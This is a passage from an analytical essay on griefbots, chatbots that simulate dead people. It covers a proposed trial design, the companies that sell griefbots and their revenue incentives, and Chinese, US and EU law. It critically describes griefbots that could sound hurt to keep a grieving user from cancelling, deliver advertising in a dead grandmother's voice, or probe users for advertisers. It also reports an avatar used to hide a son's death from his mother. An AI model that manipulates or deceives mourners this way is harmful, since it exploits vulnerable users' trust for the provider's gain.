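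A narrower version of the proposal avoids most of these problems. A company that claims its griefbot treats grief, or offers it to therapists for that purpose, should have to prove that it works, as it would for any other treatment. Companies that offer griefbots for remembrance wouldn't have to show a medical benefit but would still have to avoid foreseeable harm. The drawback is that ordinary mourners could use a griefbot before anyone knows whether it is good for them, though they already take that kind of risk when they drink alcohol, start a new relationship or move house.

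### A trial that could tell the two accounts apart

Researchers have run controlled trials of other digital help for mourners. In *Testing the Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Loss and Bereavement*, Welzel, Pabst and colleagues (2025) recruited 177 people aged 60 or over with symptoms of prolonged grief. They randomly assigned some to an online self-help programme and the rest to an active control group, which received something else. A griefbot trial could use the same design, but it would need more than one comparison.

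In a trial, adults who wanted to try a griefbot would first write a description of the person they had lost. Everyone would do this because Hatherley and colleagues think making a griefbot may itself be therapeutic, like drawing a portrait or putting together a memory box. The researchers would then randomly assign participants to one of three groups for three months. One group would talk to a griefbot that spoke in the first person as the person they had lost. Another would talk to an equally available chatbot that used the same language model but spoke as a sympathetic listener who had read the description. The last group would write both sides of imagined conversations.

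If the griefbot group did better than the group with the listener, imitating the dead person would have helped beyond providing company. If it did better than the writing group, getting replies would have helped. Comparing griefbot users only with people on a waiting list couldn't show either, because almost any kind of attention might help more than waiting.

The most important measurements would come after three months, when everyone lost access. Krueger and Osler's account predicts that the griefbot group would keep its gains. Lindemann's predicts that their grief would return, and that they would have spent less time with other people in the meantime. The researchers should therefore measure grief, social contact and closeness to the dead person at the start and at three, six and twelve months. A trial that stopped at three months would probably find that people felt comforted, which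 both accounts predict.

Taking a griefbot away from a mourner could be cruel, even if they knew the date in advance. The researchers could reduce access gradually and let anyone in serious distress keep using the griefbot, while still counting that person in their original group. A gradual ending might prevent the relapse that Lindemann predicts. If it did, that would suggest that providers could avoid some of the harm by changing how they end access. If the griefbot group did worse, a second trial could compare unlimited use with two evenings a week, since Lindemann suggests that limited use might be safer.

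The trial would have to be fairly large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly

n = 16 / d²

people in each group, where d is the difference in average grief scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. For a modest difference of d = 0.3, that is about 178 people per group, or 534 in all. If a quarter dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit about 710. Finding out whether griefbots help people two years after a death but harm them after two months would take several times as many.

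Even a trial of that size could miss rare cases of serious harm. If none of the 178 griefbot users was seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 3/178, or about 1.7 per cent. The researchers would also have good reason to exclude children and people at risk of suicide, so a reassuring result would not apply to Sam.

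## Who sells griefbots, and what does the business reward?

A paying customer may learn from a website notice that a griefbot is shutting down, whereas researchers running a trial can warn volunteers before taking one away. 字母榜's *用AI“复活”家人，似乎不是个好生意* (2026; roughly, "Using AI to 'revive' relatives doesn't seem to be a good business") reports that HereAfter AI, a service that plays back a person's own recordings, announced in July 2026 that it was closing. It told account holders to email the company if they wanted the recordings back. Two years earlier, Hansen (2024) had studied HereAfter as one of the most prominent digital afterlife programs on the market or in production.

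### What companies were selling in 2026

| Service | What it works from | Does the person take part before death? | What it produces | Price and state of the business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HereAfter AI | Stories recorded in its app | Yes | The person's own recordings, chosen to fit the question | $3.99 to $7.99 a month, or $199.99 once; closing since July 2026 |
| StoryFile | Filmed answers | Yes | Video clips, chosen to fit the question | Bankrupt in May 2024; new owner since early 2025 |
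| Eternos, now Uare.ai | The person's voice and stories | Yes | An interactive AI version of the person | Professional plan at $199.99 a month; now sells mainly to the living |
| You, Only Virtual | Messages, voice notes, questionnaires | Optional | New text and speech | Free and paid versions; a few thousand users |
| Project December | A short description and a sample of text | No | New text | A fee in advance ($5 in 2020) |
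| Super Brain | What the family supplies | No | A video avatar that converses | Chinese services of this kind cost about $150 in 2024 |
| Fu Shou Yuan | The family's materials and stories | No | A scene of two or three minutes at a memorial service, and an online memorial hall | Free at its launch in December 2023 |
| General chatbots and companion apps | The user's description | No | New text, sometimes with voice and pictures | From nothing upwards; one user paid $30 |

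Services that play a person's recordings can't work without that person's cooperation, so they have consent at least to the recording. HereAfter AI told customers that a mother and father each needed their own account, and that its standard service couldn't use recordings a family already had. In its published answers, the company explained how to cancel and obtain the audio, but not who could have the recordings deleted after the customer's death.

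Super Brain's founder, Zhang Zewei, says the company always obtains consent from the dead person's family, according to The Star's *Grief meets AI with lifelike avatars*. The family is also the customer, and the policy evidently doesn't require consent from the person who will talk to the avatar, since Super Brain supplied the avatar of a dead man to his unsuspecting mother.

Even recorded answers can convey something the person never meant. Tikvah (2026) retells a New York Times Magazine account of Peter Listro, who was dying of blood cancer when StoryFile filmed him at home to make an avatar. A producer had him say stock phrases such as "I love you too" and "bye for now". These make the avatar easier to talk to, but they also let it say "I love you too" to a great-grandchild he never met.

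Fu Shou Yuan, China's largest cemetery and funeral company, mostly offers memorial scenes that can't reply and so aren't griefbots. But it also made a replica of the television personality Cao Jingxing that chatted with guests, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Funeral homes come up with 'digital human' to mourn the dead*. The replica took nearly two months to build.

Newer companies have more ambitious marketing. In November 2025, the avatar app 2wai released an advertisement in which a family talks to a dead grandmother's avatar from before her grandson's birth until he is about to become a father. The company was in effect promising some thirty years of service, though its app had only just appeared.

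Many mourners never buy a specialised product. *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?*, a 2026 Rolling Stone article, describes Anthony, a 55-year-old lab technician who paid $30 to simulate his cousin on Botify, a companion app. Doug Adams cloned his mother's voice from more than 100 of her TikTok videos with a tool from ElevenLabs, a general voice-generation company. Griefbot companies' customer numbers leave out people like Anthony and Adams, as well as the Doubao users interviewed for *Remember You*.

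### The market may be much smaller than the headlines

None of the market figures cited here measures spending on griefbots. The best-known comes from NPR's *AI 'deadbots' are persuasive* (2025), which reports that the digital afterlife industry will probably quadruple to nearly $80 billion over the next decade. SevenPonds' *Will AI “Deadbots” Change How We Grieve?* repeats NPR's number, and the Rolling Stone article gives $78.98 billion by 2034. Neither NPR nor Rolling Stone names the forecaster, and both figures cover a much wider trade, which in NPR's definition includes any management of a person's digital assets after death. The Star's figure of 4.1 billion yuan for China in 2024 covers every kind of "digital human", including the avatars that sell products online.

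Company figures suggest that the business is small. Justin Harrison, who founded You, Only Virtual, says it has only thousands of users, and some of them use the free version. If 5,000 people each paid $20 a month, a company would take in $1.2 million a year before paying for staff and computing.

Two of the better-known companies have looked for customers other than the bereaved. Eternos made its first griefbot for Michael Bommer, an entrepreneur, so that his family could "engage with his life experiences and insights", as Fortune (2024) reported. In November 2025 the company announced $10.3 million in investment under its new name, Uare.ai, and said it would now focus on creators and professionals who want an AI version of themselves to sell their knowledge. StoryFile makes interactive exhibits for museums, and in 2026 it announced a digital double of the journalist Kara Swisher for CNN.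 字母榜 infers that grief alone can hardly support an AI start-up. Two companies are not enough to prove that, but living professionals have an advantage as customers because their avatars can earn back the subscription fee.

Large technology companies have so far only patented griefbot technology. Microsoft has patented a system for recreating people, including dead people, as interactive avatars. Meta has patented one for simulating a dead person's social media activity, and said it had no plans to go ahead with it. A patent lets its owner stop others from using a method, and companies patent many things they never sell.

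Meta's idea would nevertheless change who has to opt in. A social network doesn't need to charge mourners for a simulation, because it earns money when people read and respond to posts. A dead man's account that kept commenting on his friends' photographs could make money even if none of them had asked for it.

### When does a provider lose money if a mourner stops?

Suppose a widow has talked to a griefbot of her husband for a year and feels ready to stop. Whether that is good or bad for the provider's business depends on how it charges. The table below shows the incentives that follow from who pays for what, but it isn't evidence that any company acts on them.

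| Source of income | Effect on the provider when she stops | The most profitable user |
|---|---|---|
| One-off fee | Small gain, from lower computing costs | Pays and soon loses interest |
| Subscription | Loses the monthly fee | Never cancels |
| Payment per minute or message | Loses all further income | Talks often and at length |
| Storage paid for in advance | Small gain, unless it owes a refund | Has paid for decades and rarely logs in |
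| Advertising | Loses her attention | Talks often and trusts the voice |
| Sale of data | Gets no new data, but can still sell the old | Confides a great deal |

With a subscription, small changes in how many people leave can matter a lot. If the monthly price is p and a fraction q of customers cancel each month, the average customer pays

p / q

in total. Afterlife AI, a competitor that advertised itself to HereAfter's stranded customers, charged $14.99 a month for its cheaper plan in August 2026. If 10 per cent of its customers cancelled each month, the average customer would pay about $150. If only 5 per cent cancelled, the figure would be $300. (The cancellation rates are invented.) Halving cancellations is therefore worth as much as doubling the price.

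A provider could halve its cancellations by making a better griefbot, or by having the griefbot sound hurt when a widow mentions leaving. A company that tracked only its cancellation rate couldn't tell which of the two had caused the drop.

Critics usually focus on the incentive to increase engagement, and Kidd and Nieto McAvoy argue that the more generative services design their replies to encourage it. Payment per minute would reward a griefbot that ended every reply with a question, though it would also give users a reason to end the conversation. Under a flat subscription, every reply costs the provider money, so the ideal customer is a widow who talks to her husband's griefbot twice a year but can't bring herself to cancel. Engagement still matters because heavy users may be less likely to leave, but the provider could earn more from users who feel too guilty to cancel than from those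 who talk often.

Anthony's griefbot acted against this incentive. When he was thinking of cancelling and told it that he might slowly let his cousin go, it replied that there might be "a kernel of wisdom" in the idea. One exchange is little evidence of Botify's policy. Plausibly, training that makes a chatbot agree with its user will sometimes make it agree that the user should leave. A provider that wanted to prevent this would have to deliberately counteract that tendency.

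A single payment removes the reason to keep a mourner talking, but it leaves the company with running costs and no further income from that customer. HereAfter charged $199.99, about 25 months of its most expensive subscription, and customers could invite any number of relatives to listen free. Each relative who asked questions added a little to the company's costs. Kidd and Nieto McAvoy noted that HereAfter emphasised the "forever" character of its archive. If the company had invested the whole $199.99 at 3 per cent above inflation, it would have earned about $6 a year, or 50 cents a month, to run the account indefinitely. If an account cost more than that, the company would have needed money from new customers to keep it running.

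The buyer carries that risk. In May 2025, *You and I are gonna live for ever ... as avatars, at least* (Clarke, 2025) described HereAfter's offer this way: "For $199, you can live for ever." The closing notice came fourteen months later. A customer who had instead paid $7.99 a month would have spent about $112 by then.

Prepayment also makes the story of Henry's twenty-year contract look slightly odd. Stay, the fictional company, already has his money, so unless it owed a refund, it would save money by letting his daughter Rebecca switch the griefbot off. Its repeated reminders make more commercial sense if it hopes to sell something to Rebecca and her brother, or wants to show investors that people use the product. A real company might well behave like Stay, but out of legal caution or hope of future sales rather than because of the prepayment.

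Fu Shou Yuan has the weakest incentive to keep families using its avatars, because it gives them away and sells graves and funerals. It profits if an avatar persuades a family to choose its cemetery, but has little to gain if they still look at the avatar a year later. Few griefbot companies could copy this without a funeral business. You, Only Virtual approached funeral homes when it launched, and they showed little enthusiasm. Walker Posey, a funeral director who speaks for an American trade association, told Rolling Stone that his profession was "kind of slow to change, and maybe for good reason".

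### The grandmother who recommends a delivery service

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska also invented a story about advertising. A woman uses a service named MaNana to make a griefbot of her grandmother, who never consented to one. It comforts her at first. When her premium trial ends, the griefbot starts suggesting, in her grandmother's voice and style, that she order from a food delivery service. She feels that she has disrespected her grandmother and wants to switch the griefbot off in a fitting way, but the company hasn't provided one.

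The advertisement works because it appears to come from the woman's grandmother. A banner for the same delivery service beside the chat would be tasteless, but the woman could recognise it as the company's. When the simulated grandmother recommends the service, the company uses a lifetime of trust it did nothing to earn and attributes to the real grandmother an endorsement she never gave. In the story, the advertising also falls on the user who doesn't pay, so a mourner who couldn't afford the premium version would have the least trustworthy griefbot.

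No company in the table is documented as having done this, but some have considered it. Harrison told Charley Burlock of The Atlantic that You, Only Virtual might make non-paying users sit through a short advertisement before the conversation. According to SevenPonds, which quotes the interview, he was also considering "having the bots drop targeted advertisements in the midst of their conversations". This second idea goes beyond ordinary advertising and is the same as MaNana's business model.

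Alex Quinn, who runs StoryFile's parent company, strongly objects to having a dead relative's avatar sell things. "Why the hell would I want my grandma to say anything that's not authentic?" he told NPR, adding that it would put him off as a consumer and damage the company's reputation. But he was "absolutely interested" in other ways of making money from advertisers, such as putting a commercial break between parts of a conversation or having the avatar find out what the user likes. "We can instruct those avatars to actually probe for information," he said, giving the user's favourite athlete as an example.

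Quinn's argument from reputation is good but limited. A family that heard a dead grandmother praise a delivery service would be angry and would probably tell a journalist. But they might never notice anything wrong if she asked which team her grandson supports, because grandmothers ask that kind of question. A company's fear of disgusting its customers protects them from the crudest advertising but hardly at all from the collection of information, and Quinn draws roughly the same line himself.

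NPR's article doesn't support SevenPonds's report that companies were already testing such probing internally. Quinn did say companies were testing things internally, but NPR connects his remark to product endorsements by AI versions of living celebrities.

Disgust at advertising through the dead may also fade. James Hutson, who researches AI at Lindenwood University, told NPR that it would seem less inappropriate "once it becomes normalized and fairly common". He pointed out that a digitally altered Fred Astaire appeared in vacuum cleaner commercials in the 1990s, and that people now put up with commercials on streaming services they pay for. But viewers had never met Astaire, and they could like or dislike the commercials without believing that he knew what was good for them.

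Mourners who use ChatGPT may see advertisements sooner than customers of griefbot companies. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* describes OpenAI's introduction of advertisements that an algorithm selects for their relevance to the conversation. A woman who asks ChatGPT to speak as her grandmother and mentions that she isn't sleeping could see an advertisement for mattresses. It would be selected partly because of what she confided, though the simulated grandmother would not be recommending a mattress. The New Republic predicts that later advertisements will be harder to recognise.

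HereAfter took the firmest line on data, answering "Nope. Never." to the question of whether it would sell customers' information to other businesses. Such a promise lasts only as long as the company does, and a customer would need to know whether it would bind anyone who bought the company. Contracts also matter, and *Who Owns the Dead?* (Pacheco da Silva, Feferbaum and Salgado, 2026) examines how platforms use them to claim rights over the identities they reconstruct.

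Melissa Lunardini, chief clinical officer of the grief support company Help Texts, told Rolling Stone that some of these platforms were "commodifying the deceased". Harrison rejects this, pointing to the "predatory nature" of the wider death care industry and to his free version. Funeral companies do sell expensive things to people who are too distressed to compare prices, so his complaint about being singled out is fair. But a funeral director's bill is finite and usually comes only once. The free version is also a weaker defence if its users are the ones who will see advertisements.

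### What happens when a provider fails or changes the model

StoryFile, which had made an interactive video of the actor William Shatner, had raised $9.5 million but ran short of money when an expected round of investment didn't come. It filed for bankruptcy protection in May 2024 (Archer, 2024, *Video AI Startup StoryFile Enters Bankruptcy*) and declared assets of between $100,000 and $500,000 and debts of between $1 million and $10 million. James Fong, its chief executive at the time, said StoryFile was building a backup system so that families could still reach all their material if the company failed.

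The rescue took most of a year. In September 2024, the US Trustee's Office, which oversees bankruptcy cases, asked the judge to reject StoryFile's proposed bidding rules for a sale, according to Law360's *StoryFile, Inc*. The investment company Key 7 eventually bought the assets. StoryFile (2025) announced the purchase as a "bold new era", with products planned for businesses and institutions as well as consumers. It didn't say what the change meant for families who already had recordings, though they were fortunate that the buyer wanted to continue the business.

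HereAfter's published answers also included a plan for failure. The company expected to be around for a long time, but if it had to shut down, every customer would be able to download their recordings. The July 2026 notice offered roughly that, though customers had to ask by email. They lose the ability to ask a question and hear a fitting answer, but they keep the stories in the person's own voice.

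A generative griefbot is easier to lose than an archive because its customers have less to recover. A daughter could take her father's messages and the written instructions to another provider, but the griefbot would behave differently on a new model. If the first company had also trained a model on his messages, she would need a copy of the changed weights and somewhere to run them. Her years of saved conversations with the griefbot might be the hardest to move, because each company can store them in its own way.

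A griefbot can also change because of a dispute that doesn't involve its users. In 2021, OpenAI asked Jason Rohrer, whose Project December ran on its GPT-3 model, to add filters and monitoring and to stop customers from creating their own characters. When Rohrer refused, OpenAI ended his access, and he moved the service to other models. OpenAI had reasons to worry about what strangers might do with an unfiltered chatbot, but banning custom characters would have ended griefbots on the site, because customers had created all of them.

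People who use a general chatbot face the same problem, and no one has considered them. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in 2025, then restored it for paying users after an outcry. When ChatGPT retired several models in February 2026, many people with AI companions mourned them, an experience called "cyber widowhood" in the Rolling Stone article. Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that Soulmate, a companion app, gave its users a week's notice that it was closing after its owner sold the company. Those users lost a fictional partner, but Lunardini thinks losing access to a griefbot may feel like "losing that person twice".

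Jason Gowin, a comedian and cancer survivor, and his wife have permanent free access to You, Only Virtual because they helped test it. Their ten-year-old son, Jayce, talks to "Robo-Dad" a few times a week, although his father is alive. "You know that he'll always be there whenever you want him," Jayce says. That is how adults have presented the product to him, but the family's access can last only as long as the company exists and chooses to honour the offer.

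A provider that stays open can still put a family in a difficult position by raising its price. Competition has made griefbots cheaper for new customers, and in China the price fell from between $1,000 and $2,000 to about $150 in roughly a year. But competition is less help to a widow who has talked to the same griefbot of her husband for five years. A competitor may offer her a better model at half the price, but not the same voice or the conversations she has already had. If the monthly fee doubled, she would have to pay it or lose the griefbot, and the provider would know that when it set the price.

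## What does the law require?

Few laws were written with griefbots in mind. Most of those that apply to them are about actors, personal data or companion apps. Some protect the dead person's likeness, some the data that person left, and some the user. But if a provider doubles the price of a griefbot, the widow who talks to it has few rights beyond those in her contract.

### The dead person's face, voice and name

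China gives families an unusually broad claim. Under Article 994 of its Civil Code, the spouse, children and parents of a dead person can sue anyone who harms that person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy or remains. Other close relatives can sue only if the person left no spouse or children and both parents are dead. Cheng (2025), writing about AI "resurrection", mainly in China, points out that this gives close relatives a remedy when someone uses a dead person's likeness without consent.

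On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court told judges how to apply the article to AI. The guidance, printed in full in 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), explicitly mentions using AI to "revive" the dead. Courts should uphold the relatives' claim if someone makes or uses a digital likeness of a dead person without authorisation and this harms the person's name, likeness or reputation. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that such guidance creates no new law but carries significant practical authority.

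The guidance protects the dead less than the living. A living person can win by showing that somebody made a recognisable avatar of them without consent and used or published it. A dead person's relatives must also show harm. When fans made an avatar of the singer Qiao Renliang, his parents objected that it exposed their scars, but the fans could have replied that it left his reputation intact. His parents' best answer would be that using his face without permission itself harmed his likeness. The guidance doesn't settle whether that argument succeeds, or who can authorise a likeness when the dead person left no instructions.

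Relatives also have to prove fault, because strict liability does not apply. They have a stronger case against a platform once they have complained to it, because a provider that receives proper notice that its AI is producing infringing content and fails to act promptly is liable for the resulting harm. A Chinese father who found a chatbot of his murdered daughter, as Drew Crecente did on Character.AI, could probably use this rule to have it taken down.

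A dead person's relatives may find it harder to get faster help through an injunction, which can stop an infringement before the case is decided. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (刘, 2026), a China Youth Daily report, describes the court's guidance on injunctions, which gives the example of a living person whose face had been put into fake sexual material. The Civil Code provides these injunctions for people protecting their own personality rights, so relatives might have to persuade a judge that they qualify.

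A second set of Chinese rules would regulate avatars more directly. On 3 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on "digital virtual humans". Tang (2026) explains in *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* that these are virtual figures that simulate human appearance, so a griefbot that only sends text would fall outside the draft. The lawyer 黄 describes two of the main duties in a guide for retailers, *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*. Anyone who models a person from sensitive personal information, such as their face or voice, would need that person's separate consent, and the words "digital human" would have to stay visible throughout.

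AFP's *China seeks to rein in risks from AI 'digital humans'* (2026) describes a user whom these rules could affect. Zhang Xinyu, 47, felt depressed and lonely after her father died of cancer. She went to Super Brain and now talks online with an avatar that looks and sounds like him. Her father can't give separate consent, so applying the rule for living people to him would forbid the avatar.

The draft apparently treats the dead separately. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), by the law firm Han Kun, says the draft sets standards for using the "personality interests" of the dead, which Article 994 protects. But it explains only the rules for the living in detail, and CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) discusses personality rights without mentioning the dead. Neither commentary answers the question that matters most to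 families like Zhang's, which is whether she could authorise the avatar as her father's daughter.

The consultation on the draft measures closed on 6 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures*. On 5 August, 陈 (2026), a law professor at Nankai University, still described them as a draft in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* and urged the authorities to bring them into effect soon.

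American law starts from the commercial value of fame. California's AB 1836, in force since January 2025, forbids making or distributing a digital replica of a "deceased personality" in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording without the rights holder's permission. The ban lasts seventy years after the death, and violators owe at least $10,000. News, satire, documentaries and similar uses are exempt.

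The law defines a "deceased personality" as someone whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died, or acquired it because they died. That includes an actor, and perhaps a murder victim whose case became famous, but not most people. The law also covers a replica only if it is a highly realistic representation of a voice or visual likeness. It therefore doesn't cover a text chatbot that copies a dead film star's jokes and spelling.

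New York's law has similar limits. It protects performers and other people whose likeness had commercial value, if they lived in the state when they died. The protection lasts forty years. In December 2025 the legislature strengthened the law by requiring consent from heirs or executors for commercial uses of a dead person's likeness. A daughter who uses a griefbot of her father at home isn't selling anything, and she may well be the heir whose consent the law requires.

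Some states protect only the famous, but Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives every individual a property right in their voice and likeness, which passes to their heirs. It also makes companies liable for tools whose main purpose is to produce people's likenesses without authorisation, which could affect griefbot providers. Individuals infringe the right mainly by advertising with a likeness or making it available to the public, so a mourner who keeps a griefbot private is probably safe there too.

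The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right across the United States. Members of Congress reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and it will expire if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. It covers anyone, living or dead, famous or not. After a person dies, the right would pass to their heirs for ten years. The heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to a total of seventy, by showing that they were still using the likeness in public. An ordinary family would have no public use to show, so its protection would end after ten years. Like AB 1836, the bill concerns realistic replicas of a voice or face, and mainly forbids making them available to the public.

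In 2025, the Danish government proposed using copyright law to protect people's likenesses. The proposal would ban publishing realistic digital imitations of anyone's face, voice or other physical characteristics without consent, until fifty years after that person's death. It would apply whether or not the person was famous, with exceptions for satire and parody. A private griefbot would fall outside the rule, because the proposal covers only imitations made available to the public.

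### The data they left

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, doesn't apply to the personal data of the dead, so nobody can use it to demand that a company erase a dead woman's messages on her behalf. It does protect the living people who appear in those messages. If a friend wrote to her about a miscarriage, the friend keeps her rights against a provider that stores the conversation. Her son is exempt if he processes the messages purely for personal or household purposes, but the exemption doesn't cover the company he uploads them to.

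The GDPR lets member states make their own rules for the dead, and these vary widely:

| Country | Rule |
|---|---|
| France | People can leave directions on whether to keep, erase or pass on their data. Without directions, heirs can obtain what they need to settle the estate, along with data that resemble family keepsakes, and can close accounts |
| Denmark | The GDPR continues to apply for ten years after death |
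| Italy | People with a family reason worth protecting can exercise the dead person's data rights, but the person can forbid this in writing for online services |

French law comes closest to respecting the wishes of the dead, because it lets people leave directions about keeping and erasing their data. But someone who wants her family to keep her messages may still object to a simulation made from them. She would have to state that objection in her own words, and could not be sure it would count legally as a direction about data. The law's category of family keepsakes also helps people who want to build a griefbot, since ten years of affectionate messages fit it well.

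China's Personal Information Protection Law similarly lets close relatives consult, copy, correct or delete a dead person's information for their own legitimate interests, unless that person arranged otherwise. A daughter could use this law to get her dead father's messages out of an app and give them to Super Brain, which would still have to comply with Article 994.

The United States has no general privacy law of this kind. Most states have adopted a model act on digital assets that governs what platforms hand over after a death. A platform need not give an executor the contents of the dead person's messages unless that person agreed, for example in a will or through a setting on the platform. This can stop a family from obtaining an archive, but it does not cover messages already on the family's phones, which are enough to make a griefbot.

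Copyright may be a stronger obstacle. The writer of a letter, or of a sufficiently original message, normally owns the copyright even though the recipient owns the paper or the phone. The right passes to the writer's heirs and lasts for seventy years after death in the United States and the EU, and fifty in China. In the earlier example, Hannah's former boyfriend Craig wanted to simulate her using eight years of her messages. Her parents might be able to object that he was copying writing whose copyright they had inherited. He could argue that private copying was permitted or was fair use, and short messages such as "home by nine" are hardly original enough to protect. The parents could also raise the same objection against Beth, the sister Hannah probably would have trusted.

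### The person in the conversation

Protection for users depends much less on who died. China's Interim Measures on anthropomorphic interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to AI that simulates a person's personality and way of communicating to provide the public with ongoing emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, question answering and work assistants. A commercial griefbot fits the definition well because it sells ongoing emotional interaction.

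Article 8 forbids providers from excessively catering to users, or inducing emotional dependence, in ways that damage users' real relationships. It also forbids emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the other duties, several of which counteract the incentives of a subscription business. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. A griefbot that sounded hurt when a widow said goodbye for the last time would probably break this rule. Providers also need a user's explicit consent to share the conversations with third parties, unless another law permits it. This would limit the kind of probing for advertisers that Alex Quinn of StoryFile found interesting.

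The two-hour reminder is less useful for griefbots. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* says that two hours of continuous use must trigger a break reminder for users of any age. Latham & Watkins list it among the steps a provider must take once a user shows signs of dependence, which would make the requirement much narrower. Under either reading, the reminder would miss a widower who talks to his wife's griefbot for twenty minutes before bed but refuses to visit his daughter because of it. Providers must warn users they find overdependent, but short, regular conversations give them little evidence of overdependence.

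The measures are strictest about children. Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative, and parents cannot waive the ban. It would forbid the griefbot that the fictional Anna left for her son Sam, and "Robo-Dad", which an American ten-year-old uses although his father is alive. The ban seems right for Sam, but it applies equally to a griefbot that a child uses alone at night and one that a father uses with his son for ten minutes on an anniversary. A child can also easily evade it by registering with an adult's identity or phone number.

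An earlier draft would have protected old people in much the same way, by barring services from simulating the relatives of elderly users. The regulator consulted on that draft from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026 (Rahmat Lim, *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, 2026). The final measures seem to have dropped the ban. Latham & Watkins summarise the article on elderly users as a duty to guide them towards healthy use, display risk warnings, answer requests for help and protect their rights. Han Kun's summary is nearly identical, and neither mentions the ban. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), a report carried by the state news agency Xinhua, adds that the measures encourage companionship services for old people.

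Dropping the ban was probably an improvement, because it would have treated a clear-headed widow of 80 as less able than her daughter to decide whether to hear her husband's voice. Another rule guards against the worst case by requiring providers to take effective measures to tell users that they are dealing with AI and not a real person. A company that supplied an avatar to hide a son's death from his mother, as Super Brain did, would now appear to break that rule, even if the family meant well.

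The fines are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases or a refusal to comply, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. A large company would worry more about being ordered to close the service or being turned away by app stores, which must check a provider's safety assessment and can refuse to list an app without one.

American states have concentrated on disclosure, suicide and children. California's SB 243, signed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have protocols against content that encourages suicide and, every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. New York's S3008C requires operators to remind users that they are talking to a computer, detect signs of suicidal thinking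 and refer users who show them to crisis services. Both laws define companions by the relationship the system can sustain, so they can cover a griefbot even though neither refers to the dead. New York's definition includes retaining information from earlier conversations, so a service that remembered nothing between conversations might not be covered.

Laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect on 1 January 2027 go further for minors by restricting manipulative techniques such as reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment. A griefbot might violate these restrictions by telling a 15-year-old girl "please don't leave me again", but not by telling her grandmother the same thing, because the restrictions don't protect adults. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the safety of their companion chatbots. Almost a year later,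 the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security.

The EU's AI Act also relies on disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with AI. The duty doesn't apply when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. A mourner who has just uploaded her father's letters to a chatbot hardly needs to be told, but an old woman does if she gets a video call from a simulation of her son and believes it is him. The realistic face and voice are a reason to think the exception doesn't apply in her case.

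The Act also bans systems that cause significant harm by distorting people's behaviour, either through manipulation or by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Grief isn't on that list, so a lawyer for a bereaved user would have to prove manipulation or argue that losing a husband counts as a social situation, which would be a strained reading. Stricter rules may come. Han Kun reports that some members of the European Parliament want to classify AI companions as high-risk. It also reports that Italy's data protection authority fined the companion app Replika five million euros.

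### When Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao removed their personas

The Chinese measures had a large effect before anyone enforced them. Tencent's Yuanbao removed its custom personas on 30 June 2026. In early July, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would do the same around 15 July, when the measures took effect. Users got about ten days' notice. Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen had 166 million, and millions of people had formed relationships with personas on the two platforms.

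Some of those personas simulated dead relatives or partners, and their users had spent years shaping how they spoke. These users mourned on Rednote, a Chinese social network. Others were angry about losing a companion they had come to regard as a lover, while some parents were relieved that their small children would stop talking to a persona. Just Security reports these reactions but not how common each was, and nobody seems to have counted the griefbots that disappeared. But most of the people interviewed for *Remember You* had used Doubao, so the number could be large.

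The measures entitled users to copy and delete their conversations. Copying would preserve what a simulated grandmother had said, but not the griefbot itself. A user who had shaped the persona through years of corrections might not have a written description to paste into another chatbot. The law also requires advance notice when a service closes, though Latham & Watkins mention no minimum period. Ten days is short for anyone who wants to say goodbye slowly, and a user who doesn't log in during that time would miss the chance to say goodbye at all.

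ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its own companion app. The closure therefore looks like a way to move emotional companionship to a separate product, where the new duties would not burden the company's main assistant, rather than end it. Maoxiang reportedly had its own review and anti-addiction systems. But its privacy policy of 15 July said only that the app "may" require age verification, and the mode for minors was optional. Smaller persona apps kept operating.

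The published summaries of the measures include no requirement that platforms remove adults' personas. The measures ban inducing dependence, but not simulating a dead husband for his widow. However, the term "ongoing emotional interaction" is vague, and providers have to judge for themselves what it includes. A company with hundreds of millions of users could lose much more by misjudging this than it could gain from its griefbots, so removing every custom persona was the cautious choice.

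The case for China's rule is that someone has to act before the harm is obvious. In America, enforcement mostly begins with a lawsuit or an attorney general, by which time a user may have been hurt. China requires a safety assessment before launch and again when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Chen Liang, a law dean quoted in the Xinhua report, expects the measures to push companies away from pursuing immersion and user loyalty and towards healthier interaction with clear limits. That is a sensible aim when a provider can profit from a mourner who can't bring herself to cancel. The rule also addresses dependence in adults, whereas American laws against manipulative design mostly protect minors.

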